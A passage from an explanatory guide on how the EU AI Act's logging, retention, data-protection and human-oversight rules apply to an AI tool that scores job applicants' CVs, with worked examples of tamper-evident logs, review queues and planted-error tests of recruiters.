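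His criterion has other limits. It gives only necessary conditions, so a record that meets them can still be false or incomplete. It doesn't cover statistical questions, such as whether the tool discriminates against people with career breaks. It would also be trivial if the logs that companies already keep contain the typing and the relations. He has designed an experiment to find out, in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions. One would get a plain action log, another the log plus the data's sources, and the third the full typed record. He hadn't run it when he published the report in July 2026.

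The software company can test the log on a small scale before release. It could give the logs of 20 test applications to a colleague who didn't build the tool and ask her which model scored each candidate, whether the tool read the CV correctly, who could have changed the result and whether that person did. She should be allowed to answer "Cannot tell from this record". Each time she does, the company has found a missing field that it can still add.

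## Keeping, protecting and handing over logs

The candidate who scored 68 in March 2028 complained in June. If the software company had deleted its log in May, nobody could have found out whether the tool overlooked her degree. The Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs and lets authorities demand them, but leaves much of the detail to data protection law.

### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

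Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the system's automatically generated logs, to the extent that the provider controls them. The provider must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, unless EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page has the full wording. Deployers have the same duty under Article 26(6), according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. For the CV tool, both duties start on 2 December 2027.

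Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law keep the logs as part of the records they must already keep under that law. A bank that used the CV tool would therefore need to check its own sector's rules, which may not answer every question. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the American rules for broker-dealers settle whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts and retrieved documents as records.

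Article 18 sets a much longer retention period for other material. The provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which summarises the article, also lists any decisions by outside assessors and any changes they approved.

The ten-year rule does cover test logs, because the technical documentation must include them. If the company starts selling the tool in late 2027, it must keep its record of the test on 1,000 CVs until late 2037. It should remove the names from those CVs before the test.

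Papers on the Act often confuse these articles. Buscemi and colleagues attribute the duty to keep logs to Article 18. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) corrects its own early draft, which treated ten years as the period for all records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 20, the number in the Commission's 2021 proposal; in the final Act, Article 20 covers corrective action. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) gives the six months correctly but uses the old starting date, August 2026, and a maximum fine of 7% of turnover, which applies to banned practices.

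A company that made the first of these mistakes, believing that Article 18 covered its logs, might keep applicants' CVs for ten years, which would be very hard to justify under the GDPR.

### Who controls the CV tool's logs

The Act doesn't define control. The most practical reading is that a company controls a log if it can decide whether to keep or delete it. This differs from the GDPR, where the "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The employer is normally the controller of its applicants' data, even if the logs are on someone else's computers.

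If the tool runs on the software company's servers, that company controls the logs and Article 19 applies to it. The employer controls any copies it has downloaded, and arguably the logs it has a contractual right to export. Contracts usually require the software company to delete all personal data when the customer leaves. The GDPR makes an exception for data that EU law requires a company to store, so the software company can keep the logs for the rest of the six months. The contract should make this clear.

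The employer should still export the logs regularly. Under Article 18, member states must decide how the technical documentation stays available if a provider goes bankrupt, but Article 19 has no such provision for logs.

If the tool runs on the employer's own servers, the employer must keep the logs under Article 26(6), and the software company may not control any logs. The main danger is that many servers delete old logs by default after 30 or 90 days to save space, and the employer may not notice until someone asks for them. The software company should set the default retention period to at least six months and warn the employer if anyone shortens it.

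*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the evidence that smaller deployers are likely to lack. A written policy is weak proof, so each quarter the employer could instead pick a job application from five months ago and check that it can retrieve the complete record.

In both arrangements, the tool sends text to the language model through the supplier's interface, so both the tool and the supplier may record the same call. The tool's record falls under Article 19 or 26(6), but the supplier's record falls under neither because the supplier is not the provider or deployer of the high-risk system.

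### Why the supplier's records don't fill the gap

As of mid-2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default, or longer in some cases, such as when the law requires it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes inputs and outputs sent through its interface within 30 days, also with exceptions. Thirty days is about a sixth of the six-month minimum in Article 19.

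Some customers have arrangements under which the supplier keeps nothing, so the software company's log is the only one. Qualifying organisations can choose zero retention, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page. Anthropic's *API and data retention* guide describes an equivalent arrangement, in which Anthropic doesn't store prompts or answers once it has returned the response.

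These settings can also depend on the model. Anthropic requires customers with zero retention to switch storage on before they can use certain models. If the software company moved to one of these models, the supplier would start storing CVs, even though the employer may have told candidates that their CVs would not be stored. The company should check its retention settings again whenever it changes models.

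Default retention periods can be too short or too long. Anthropic stores session transcripts from some of its desktop applications for six years unless the customer sets another finite period. An employer whose recruiters screen CVs in such an application could end up with far more personal data than it needs.

The company also can't count on being able to query the same model later. Ku and Siddiqui report 22 retirements of hosted models at three suppliers, with a median life of about 16 months. They also compared one model with the replacement its host recommended, and the two disagreed on 19 of 50 cases that each had to approve or decline. The comparison reused older results in which the models had different settings, so 38% is only a rough indication, but it is enough to show that a replacement's output isn't reliable evidence of what the original model did.

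The software company therefore has to store every call itself. With 10,000 applications a month, five calls to the model for each and 20 kilobytes a call, this takes

10,000 × 5 × 20 KB = 1,000,000 KB = 1 GB a month

or 6 GB over six months. This includes the complete text of every call, which is why it exceeds the 100 megabytes a month needed for one compact record per candidate. It would still fit on a cheap memory stick, which is part of the problem. The company has no financial reason to delete anything, and those 6 GB contain the career histories of up to 60,000 people.

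### Reconciling the log with data protection law

The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Companies must comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act, because the AI Act's amended Article 2(7), as reproduced by the European Union, leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two provisions that don't concern logs.

Article 19's six-month minimum applies "unless provided otherwise", but the better reading is that the GDPR does not shorten it for anything Article 12 requires the log to contain. The GDPR has no fixed retention period that contradicts Article 19, and it expressly accepts a legal obligation as a ground for processing personal data. Reading the phrase to let the GDPR shorten the six months whenever storage seems unnecessary would leave very little of the minimum.

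Article 12 probably doesn't require logging every prompt and answer in full. The company needs another justification for keeping text beyond the legal minimum, such as investigating errors or defending itself against claims. Both are good reasons for a tool that scores job applicants, but the company should write them down before it starts collecting the text.

The same distinction matters if a candidate asks the company to erase her data. Under Article 17(3) of the GDPR, the company can refuse if it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or to deal with legal claims. It can therefore keep the required log entries, and probably the full text while a claim is still possible. It can't use these exceptions to keep her CV for training the next version of the tool or for advertising other vacancies. It should tell her which data it is keeping and when the data will be deleted.

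Keeping the log for six months from the date of the score may not be long enough. Suppose the tool scores the candidate on 14 March, the employer rejects her on 30 May, and national law gives her five months to bring a discrimination claim. She has until 30 October, but a log kept for exactly six months would be deleted on 14 September. The company should count the retention period from the end of the recruitment procedure.

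There are several ways to reduce the risk to candidates, and each makes some investigations harder:

| Method | What it achieves | Its weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pseudonyms: an application number replaces the name | A reviewer can check a score without knowing whose it is | Employers and dates in the CV often still identify the person, and the GDPR still applies |
| Separate stores for CV text, scores and the list of names | A leak or a curious employee exposes less | The company must remember to delete from all of them |
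| Hashes in place of text | The company can confirm that a file hasn't changed | Nobody can see what the model read, or check it for discrimination |
| Tiered retention: the full text goes first | The most sensitive data has the shortest life | The company can't investigate a complaint that arrives after the first deletion |

Hashing does not reliably anonymise data that has few possible values. For example, a whole-number score from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values, so anyone with its hash can hash each one and find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the score before hashing it, and keeping that number secret.

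For the CV tool, a combination of measures works best. The company can use pseudonyms and keep data in separate stores from the first day. It can delete the full text six months after the employer has informed all the candidates. It can keep scores, versions and results without names for, say, two years to look for patterns of discrimination, after which it needs only totals.

Deleting too much can harm the people data protection law is meant to protect. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British court case about police facial recognition. To protect people's privacy, the police had deleted the images of those the system didn't recognise, which made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. Keeping only the logs of successful candidates would make a recruitment system harder to assess in the same way.

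### Showing that nobody has changed the log

A company facing a discrimination claim has a motive to alter its records to help its case. Article 12 doesn't mention protection against tampering, but such protection matters if the log is to persuade anyone outside the company. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a record that someone can edit without leaving a trace is no stronger than an internal note. American broker-dealers that keep electronic records must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate the original. The software company could adopt either method.

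Append-only storage lets ordinary users add new entries but not change old ones, though an administrator may be able to switch the restriction off. A hash chain makes changes to old entries detectable. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so changing one entry affects all the later hashes.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version shows the principle. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new score and take the remainder after dividing by 97. With a starting value of 10, three scores give:

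| Entry | Score | Original hash | Hash if the first score becomes 71 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68 | 41 | 44 |
| 2 | 74 | 70 | 91 |
| 3 | 55 | 60 | 13 |

If someone changes the 68 to 71 without changing the hashes, recalculating the chain will reveal the edit. But an administrator could recalculate all three hashes and produce a consistent new chain. Zhang acknowledges that a more sophisticated design has the same weakness, because a person with full control of the computer can rebuild the log.

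The remedy is to put the latest hash where the software company can't change it, for example by sending it every night to the employer and to an independent timestamping service. If the employer received 60 on the night of the score and the log now ends in 13, the log must have changed since then.

To prove that one entry belongs to a long chain, the company has to go through the whole chain. A Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines hashes in pairs, is more efficient. In Zhang's system, the proof for one entry in a log of 10,000 is only 448 bytes, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. The company could therefore show an authority one candidate's entry and prove that it is unaltered without revealing the data of the other 9,999.

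Like the signatures on an agent's records, a hash chain or Merkle tree can't prove that the log is true or complete. An attacker can also delete the most recent entries and leave a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that this can be detected only with copies held elsewhere. A dishonest company could keep two valid logs and show each to a different person, which the two people could detect by comparing hashes.

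Entries can also be lost before they enter the chain, for instance if the computer crashes after showing a score but before saving the entry. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) focuses on this moment because tamper-evident logs are much older than today's AI. The CV tool should display a score only after it has safely stored the entry.

The company can keep a log that nobody can change and still delete personal data. It can store the text outside the chain and put only a hash of the text, protected by a secret random number, in the chain. When the data is due for deletion, the company deletes the text and the random number, and the chain remains intact.

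Another option is to encrypt each candidate's text and destroy the key. This works only if nobody can recreate the key. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a design in which the software derives many keys from one master key, so the company would have to destroy or replace the master key too. The paper doesn't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, and a cautious company would delete the encrypted text as well.

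### Who can demand the logs

Under Article 21, a competent authority can make a reasoned request for access to the logs that the provider controls. For the CV tool, that authority would normally be the national market surveillance authority. Article 26(12) requires the employer to cooperate with authorities. It doesn't mention logs, but the duty would have little effect if the employer could withhold them.

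Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights ask the market surveillance authority for the information they need, and that authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. These bodies keep any powers under other laws to ask companies directly.

Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power covers only the systems that the AI Office supervises itself, so it doesn't apply to the CV tool, though it would apply to a rival tool sold by the model supplier. Articles 19 and 21 don't give national authorities an equivalent power, so a company could legally delete a log the day before an authority requests it.

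The software company should stop the automatic deletion itself as soon as it learns of a complaint or an investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise companies in this position to also copy the document stores that the system searches and preserve the versions of its settings, because both may change during the investigation.

Candidates can't use Article 21 of the AI Act, but Article 15 of the GDPR gives them a right of access to their personal data. They can ask the employer for a copy, including the score and the summary of their CV, and the employer must normally reply within a month.

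### Explaining a rejection

A copy of the data may not show why a job applicant was rejected. Article 86 gives her a right to have the employer explain, clearly and meaningfully, the tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Missing an interview because of an unfair score could well qualify.

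Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only where EU law doesn't already provide one. The GDPR does so for decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can be such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. If recruiters never open CVs below the cut-off, the candidate may therefore have a claim under the GDPR. The employer needs much the same evidence under either law.

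With a good log, the employer could write:

> The tool compared your CV with the job description and gave it 68 points out of 100. Only candidates with at least 70 went on the shortlist. The tool did not count your degree because your university was missing from its list of recognised degrees. No recruiter opened your CV before the vacancy closed.

The first three sentences come from the tool's records, so if the tool runs on the software company's servers, the employer needs a contractual right to obtain those records quickly. Punzi and colleagues warn that missing information about the model ultimately affects the person the system assesses.

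The log can't show why the model chose 68 and not 75. Even if the model wrote reasons for the score, they aren't reliable evidence of how it arrived at the number. Ku and Siddiqui examined repeated runs of the same cases by two Llama models. The wording of the reasons changed in 40 of 100 combinations of model and case, and in 38 of those 40 the decision stayed the same. Ku and Siddiqui compared exact wording, so some of the changes may be harmless rephrasing. The employer should still quote the reasons in the log as text the model produced at the time, and not ask the model for a new explanation in June.

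Article 86 sets no deadline for the candidate's request. If she asks after the company has deleted the full text, the employer may be able to give her only the score and the cut-off. This is another reason to keep the text for as long as a claim is realistic.

### How record-keeping changes the work

We have assumed so far that more complete records make a company easier to hold to account. Chappidi and colleagues argue that such records also change the work they describe. They call this "accountability capture", after a 1990s idea that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it.

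In a survey of 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. But 23 reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of data to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. A hash chain would have exposed this if the true data had entered the log first.

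The survey relied on volunteers from an online platform, most with no more than five years' experience, and it wasn't about logs under the AI Act. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to what will happen at employers that use a CV tool. But the mechanism is still plausible. If the log records whether a recruiter opened each CV, she can open each one for two seconds, and the log will show reviews that never took place.

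The records can also be used to monitor staff. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations used records to monitor or improve employees' performance, while only 18% agreed that reuse of the data was a concern. The CV tool's log shows how many applications a recruiter handles, how long she spends on each and how often she disagrees with the score. A manager who used the log to reward speed would encourage her to accept whatever the tool suggests.

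Several rules restrict an employer's use of logs to monitor staff. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. This rule clearly covers employees who apply for another job in the company, but it is less certain that it covers the recruiter who operates the hiring tool. The recruiter's log entries are personal data in either case, and the GDPR allows member states to set stricter rules for employees' data. Using AI to rate recruiters from the log could be a separate high-risk use under Annex III.

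The employer needs to keep the recruiter in the log, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a person had reviewed the score. It can use a pseudonym in routine reports and reveal her name only when someone investigates a particular decision. It should agree with workers' representatives in advance who may reveal the name and for what reasons, and rule out using the log to set speed targets.

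## Arranging human oversight that works

If a recruiter opens each CV for only two seconds, the log will be complete but the review won't help any candidate. Under Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in full, human oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Oversight is required in addition to accuracy, so the software company can't justify selling a tool that scores people badly by saying that a recruiter will correct it.

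### From Article 14(4) to the recruiter's screen

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. They must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Article 14(4) lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the CV tool they could look like this:

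| Article 14(4) | In the tool | In the recruiter's routine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong | Accuracy figures next to the results; a warning on scanned CVs and untested languages | Before her first vacancy, she works through 20 CVs that the tool got wrong |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | The score stays hidden until she has recorded her own view | She regularly sees how many planted errors she caught |
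| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Each reason for a score links to a line in the CV | She knows that 68 and 71 may be the same result with different luck |
| (d) Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | One click moves a candidate on or off the shortlist, whatever the score | She doesn't need a manager's permission |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | A button pauses scoring for a vacancy | She knows when to press it, and who decides on restarting |

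Point (b) requires only that people can remain aware of automation bias. A recruiter can know about the bias and still follow the score when she reaches her two-hundredth CV of the day. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of this wording and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers. It is risky for a provider to rely only on a banner reading "AI can make mistakes", because Article 14(1) still requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*.

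Under point (d), reversing a result is harder than overriding one. If the tool emails a rejection as soon as it calculates a score, the recruiter can move the candidate back onto the shortlist but can't unsend the email. The tool should therefore hold rejection emails for a day or two, or until the recruiter has closed the vacancy.

Point (e) requires the stop button to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". For a CV tool, this means that no applicant loses a chance because the recruiter pressed the button halfway through a batch. The tool should pass any unscored CVs to the recruiter and send no emails in the meantime.

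(For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The CV tool has no such rule.)

### What the employer has to arrange

Article 26 sets out the employer's duties, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus did not change the relevant paragraphs. Under Article 26(1), the employer must use the tool according to its instructions. If these require a recruiter to read every CV that scores between 60 and 69, the employer must find someone to do it, though Article 26(3) lets it decide how to organise its staff.

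Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Competence means the recruiter could judge these CVs without the tool. Authority means she can invite a candidate with a score of 55 without having to defend the choice to a manager who prefers the ranking.

The support that human overseers need is mostly time. Checking 10,000 job applications a month at two minutes each takes about 333 hours. A full-time recruiter works perhaps 150 hours a month, so if she checked them all alone, she would have 54 seconds for each and no time for other work.

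Article 26(4) requires the employer to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. For the CV tool, this mainly means the job description. If the description asks for a driving licence that the job doesn't need, the tool will mark down suitable applicants without one, and no test by the software company would have revealed the problem.

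Under Article 26(5), the employer must monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions for use. If the employer has reason to consider that using the tool as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If a recruiter notices many good candidates returning from parental leave among the rejections, she needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs the power to switch the tool off. The employer also needs a plan for recruiting without the tool.

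Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Since the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to help staff develop that literacy, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Recital 8 of the Omnibus gives the burden on smaller companies as the main reason for the change. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that companies don't need certificates or standard courses, but recommends that they keep records of the measures they take.

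The recruiter still needs the competence that Article 26(2) requires of anyone who oversees a high-risk system. An hour's general course on AI might satisfy Article 4 but leave the employer in breach of Article 26.

### Which CVs the recruiter reads

In the most common way of overseeing a tool like this, which is also the worst, the recruiter reads the shortlist, removes unsuitable candidates and invites the rest. In the test on 1,000 CVs, she would read 280 and could remove the 40 unqualified people among them, but she would never see the 60 qualified people the tool had rejected. The employer could truthfully say that a person approves every interview, but nobody would have reviewed the rejections, which are what harm candidates.

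If a month's 10,000 applications resemble the test, the tool wrongly rejects 600 qualified people. The main designs compare as follows, at two minutes a CV:

| What the recruiter reads | CVs a month | Hours | Wrongly rejected people she sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shortlist only | 2,800 | 93 | 0 of 600 |
| Every result | 10,000 | 333 | 600 |
| The shortlist and a random tenth of the rest | 3,520 | 117 | About 60 |
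| The shortlist and all scores from 60 to 69 | 4,000 | 133 | About 360 |

Having the recruiter approve every output is less safe than it looks. It saves hardly any work compared with having no tool, so the employer will be tempted to give her less time, and she will start to approve results without reading them.

A random sample of 720 rejected CVs helps few candidates directly, but it is enough to estimate the share of qualified people among the rejected to within about two percentage points. The employer will therefore find out if that share doubles after a model update.

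Reviewing uncertain cases is the most efficient way to find the people the tool missed. The figure of 360 comes from the accuracy test, in which lowering the cut-off from 70 to 60 found 36 more qualified people per thousand CVs. The other 240 score below 60, some perhaps because the tool completely misread a CV and gave it a 20 without flagging the score as uncertain. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025; also hosted by the Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, 2025) lists the belief that systems will hand atypical cases to a person among several flawed assumptions about human oversight.

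With independent judgement, the recruiter reads the CV and records a yes or a no before seeing the tool's score. If her answer conflicts with the score, she looks at the CV again. The employer can combine this with any of the designs above, but it works badly on a pile labelled "shortlist" because the label already shows how the tool rated the candidates.

A sensible arrangement for the CV tool is a single queue in mixed order, with the scores hidden. It would contain the 2,800 shortlisted CVs, the 1,200 that scored from 60 to 69 and a random 300 of the remaining 6,000, and would include about 372 of the 600 people the tool wrongly rejected. Reading these 4,300 CVs would take 143 hours a month, nearly a full-time job, plus time for second looks. An employer that can't provide those hours shouldn't use the tool on 10,000 applications, even if it bought the tool to avoid reading CVs.

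Recruiters can also search for candidates themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes how recruiters at Jobindex, a recruitment company, assess the algorithm's recommendations and supplement them with manual searches. A keyword search through the rejected CVs would find some people whose scores were far too low, but would miss those whose text the tool had scrambled.

### Whether people catch the errors

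The figures so far show only which errors the recruiter could catch. Research on whether people do catch such errors began long before language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts that Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. A 2012 review, mainly of clinical software, documented how often over-reliance happens and what reduces it, and Passi and Vorvoreanu reviewed about 60 further studies in 2022. This earlier work established that the problem is real, but aids such as cockpit warning lights don't produce persuasive text about a candidate, as a language model can.

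*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a distinction from the older research that is still useful. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. The recruiter makes an error of commission when she rejects a good candidate because of a low score, and an error of omission when she overlooks a gap in a candidate's qualifications because the tool gave no warning.

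The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a recent randomised experiment that is especially relevant to interface design. In it, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI assistance, and some of the suggestions were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The suggestions were labelled as coming from an AI system, so knowing the source was evidently not enough to ensure that participants corrected the errors.

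Overriding a score in the CV tool should therefore take no more effort than accepting it. Many companies would make overriding more work by requiring a written reason for every override, because reasons are useful in the log. A fairer rule is to ask for a short reason for both overrides and acceptances, or for a random sample of each.

Biased recommendations from language models can also alter people's hiring decisions, as Caliskan and colleagues found in the experiment *No Thoughts Just AI* (cited in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). If the CV tool undervalues candidates with career breaks, the recruiter may therefore pass the bias on instead of correcting it.

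*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* describes an earlier recruitment experiment in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, and with higher-quality AI performed worse than inexperienced ones. The researchers called this "falling asleep at the wheel". The result suggests that a more accurate tool can make its overseers less careful, so the employer should test its recruiters again after every major upgrade. The paper also describes a study in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. The two findings are compatible, since a recruiter can prefer a colleague's advice and still not check the tool's.

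Letting people judge first reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with one from the general public. Participants made an identification, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment measured only errors of commission, not how often people miss what the AI leaves out.

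*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. For the CV tool, an explanation such as "strong leadership profile" sounds convincing but takes as long to check as reading the whole CV, whereas "led a team of six, 2021 to 2024", with a link to the relevant line, takes five seconds. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness led participants to make fairer parole decisions when using AI recommendations. Parole decisions differ from recruitment, but a note that the CV tool finds only 60% of qualified people with career breaks would be the same general kind of explanation.

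The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. If the recruiter has to explain five randomly chosen decisions to her manager each week, she has a reason to read carefully. Speed targets would discourage this.

Such experiments may overstate how prone professional recruiters are to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

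Expert reviewers probably do better than online workers when they have time. But the survey's explanation is that the online workers had no incentive to review the recommendations properly and wanted to finish quickly. A recruiter who has 54 seconds per CV is in much the same position, whatever her expertise. General research can't show how well she will perform, so the employer has to measure it.

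Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, so a second language model cannot replace them. A second model might also trust the first too readily. *Trusting the Tool* studies whether models that audit software defer too much to another tool's assurances.

### Testing with planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the CV tool has an override button, but testing whether recruiters press it when they should requires giving them results known to be wrong.

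The employer, with the software company's help, could add 160 fictional applications to a month's queue. Half would have correct scores, and the other half would be from qualified candidates given a low score for the test. The recruiter would see the score before judging half of the applications in each group, and would judge the rest before seeing it. The applicants must be fictional so that no real person loses an interview, and the recruiter should know that tests take place but not which CVs are part of them. At two minutes per application, the test would take her a little over five hours.

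Suppose that with the score visible, the reviewer catches 22 of 40 errors (55%) and wrongly changes 2 of the 40 correct results. With the score hidden at first, she catches 34 of 40 errors (85%). Because the samples are small, the 95% intervals are wide, running from about 40 to 69% for the first catch rate and from 11 to 49 percentage points for the improvement. The result is still good evidence that hiding the score helps.

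The catch rates also change the comparison of designs. If the recruiter reads all 7,200 rejected CVs with the scores visible, she spends 240 hours and finds about 330 of the 600 qualified people. If she reads only the 1,200 CVs that scored from 60 to 69, with the scores hidden, she spends 40 hours and finds about 306. (Real borderline candidates may be harder to judge than invented ones, so both figures are probably optimistic.)

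Many employers will prefer to watch the override rate, the share of results that the recruiter changes, because the log already contains it. On its own it proves nothing. If e is the tool's error rate, c is the share of errors she catches and f is the share of correct results she wrongly changes, then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The employer sees only the override rate. A rate of 2% could come from a recruiter who catches every error in a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, or from one who catches a fifth of the errors in a tool that is wrong 10% of the time.

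An override rate can look right even when the reviewer misses many errors. If 10% of results are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides 10% of results. With the scores visible, the recruiter in the test would override 55% of the wrong results and 5% of the correct ones. Her override rate would also be 10% (0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.05), although she would miss almost half the errors. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* measures automation bias as the rate at which participants agreed with the AI. That measure needs similar care because it includes agreement with correct advice, which isn't a bias. The employer should count agreement on planted errors separately.

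Time per case helps to interpret the other figures. If the median is eight seconds, the recruiter isn't reading CVs, whatever her override rate. A long time is weaker evidence that she is reading carefully, because she may have left the CV open during lunch. The most useful sign is whether she spends longer on results that turn out to be wrong. If she doesn't, she probably isn't noticing anything unusual about them.

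The test results should lead to changes in the queue, the interface or the hours available before anyone blames the recruiter. If she expects a reprimand for each missed error, she may start overriding scores at random. The test includes correct results as well to detect this, because random overrides will raise the rate of wrongly changed results.

### What the draft standard covers

The European draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Older documents, such as the human oversight guide that AESIA revised in December 2025, still refer to it as part of prEN 18229-1. According to the British listing, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It isn't specific to any sector, so it won't specify, for example, how many CVs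 an employer should read.

DIN's contents list shows where the emphasis lies. Providers start from risk scenarios and the time available to react, then select and document their measures. The draft sorts these into three categories, and the CV tool could use all of them:

- retrospective review, such as the random sample of rejected CVs
- intervention triggered by an alert, such as a warning that the tool couldn't read a file
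- continuous monitoring, such as a display of shortlisting rates for each vacancy

Disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving to a safe state each have their own clause. Another clause covers overload and conflict, and would apply to a recruiter with 10,000 applications.

Most usefully, the draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. If the final version keeps both, a provider that wants the presumption of conformity will find it hard to rely on a warning banner alone. The draft also limits how much residual risk providers can leave to measures that deployers carry out. In February 2026, VDE expected the standard to have providers include competency requirements for overseers in the instructions for use. An employer could then check its recruiters against a written description instead of guessing what "necessary competence" means.

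### Whether oversight shifts the blame

Critics argue that rules like Article 14 protect companies more than the people they are meant to protect. A recruiter who receives thousands of fluent, mostly correct results can't check them properly in the time she has, but her name is on every decision. When the tool turns out to have rejected people unfairly, the software company can say that a person was in charge, and the employer can name the recruiter. Critics sometimes call someone in her position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

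The evidence supports much of this. People miss errors, particularly when checking takes effort, and the EDPS also lists as a flawed assumption the idea that automation doesn't influence human judgement. A company that knows this and still presents the recruiter as its main safeguard is using her as an excuse.

The argument is less convincing as a reading of the Act, though, because Articles 14 and 26 put no duty on the recruiter herself. If nobody could realistically catch the errors, the provider has failed to design a tool that people can oversee effectively. If a competent person could catch them in two minutes but the employer allows her 20 seconds, the employer has failed to give her the necessary support. Her log entries can also help her, because 120 approvals in 14 seconds are evidence about her workload as well as her diligence.

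The remaining risk is that the software company, as provider, could use the instructions for use to shift its design problem onto the employer, who must follow them as deployer. Adding the sentence "A recruiter must carefully review every result" would give the employer 333 hours of work. The employer could object under Article 14(3), which requires measures left to the deployer to be appropriate for the deployer to carry out. It is hard to see how a review that takes as long as doing the job by hand could be appropriate for a tool sold to save time.

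Before buying recruitment software, an employer should ask the vendor how many hours a month the prescribed oversight takes and what share of planted errors recruiters caught under those conditions. If the vendor can't say what share they caught, it doesn't know whether its oversight works. If they caught 55%, both companies know that recruiters will miss nearly half the errors, and neither can later claim it expected recruiters to catch them.

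## Proving conformity and checking someone else's proof

The file that the software company uses to show that its CV tool complies with the Act should include the share of planted errors that recruiters catch. The company assesses this file itself, and an employer or an authority may examine it afterwards.

### Six steps to market

For a stand-alone system under Annex III, the provider has to:

1. Set up a quality management system under Article 17, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, risk management and incident reporting, and a record of who is responsible for what.
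2. Write the technical documentation that Annex IV requires for this particular system.
3. Carry out the conformity assessment under Article 43.
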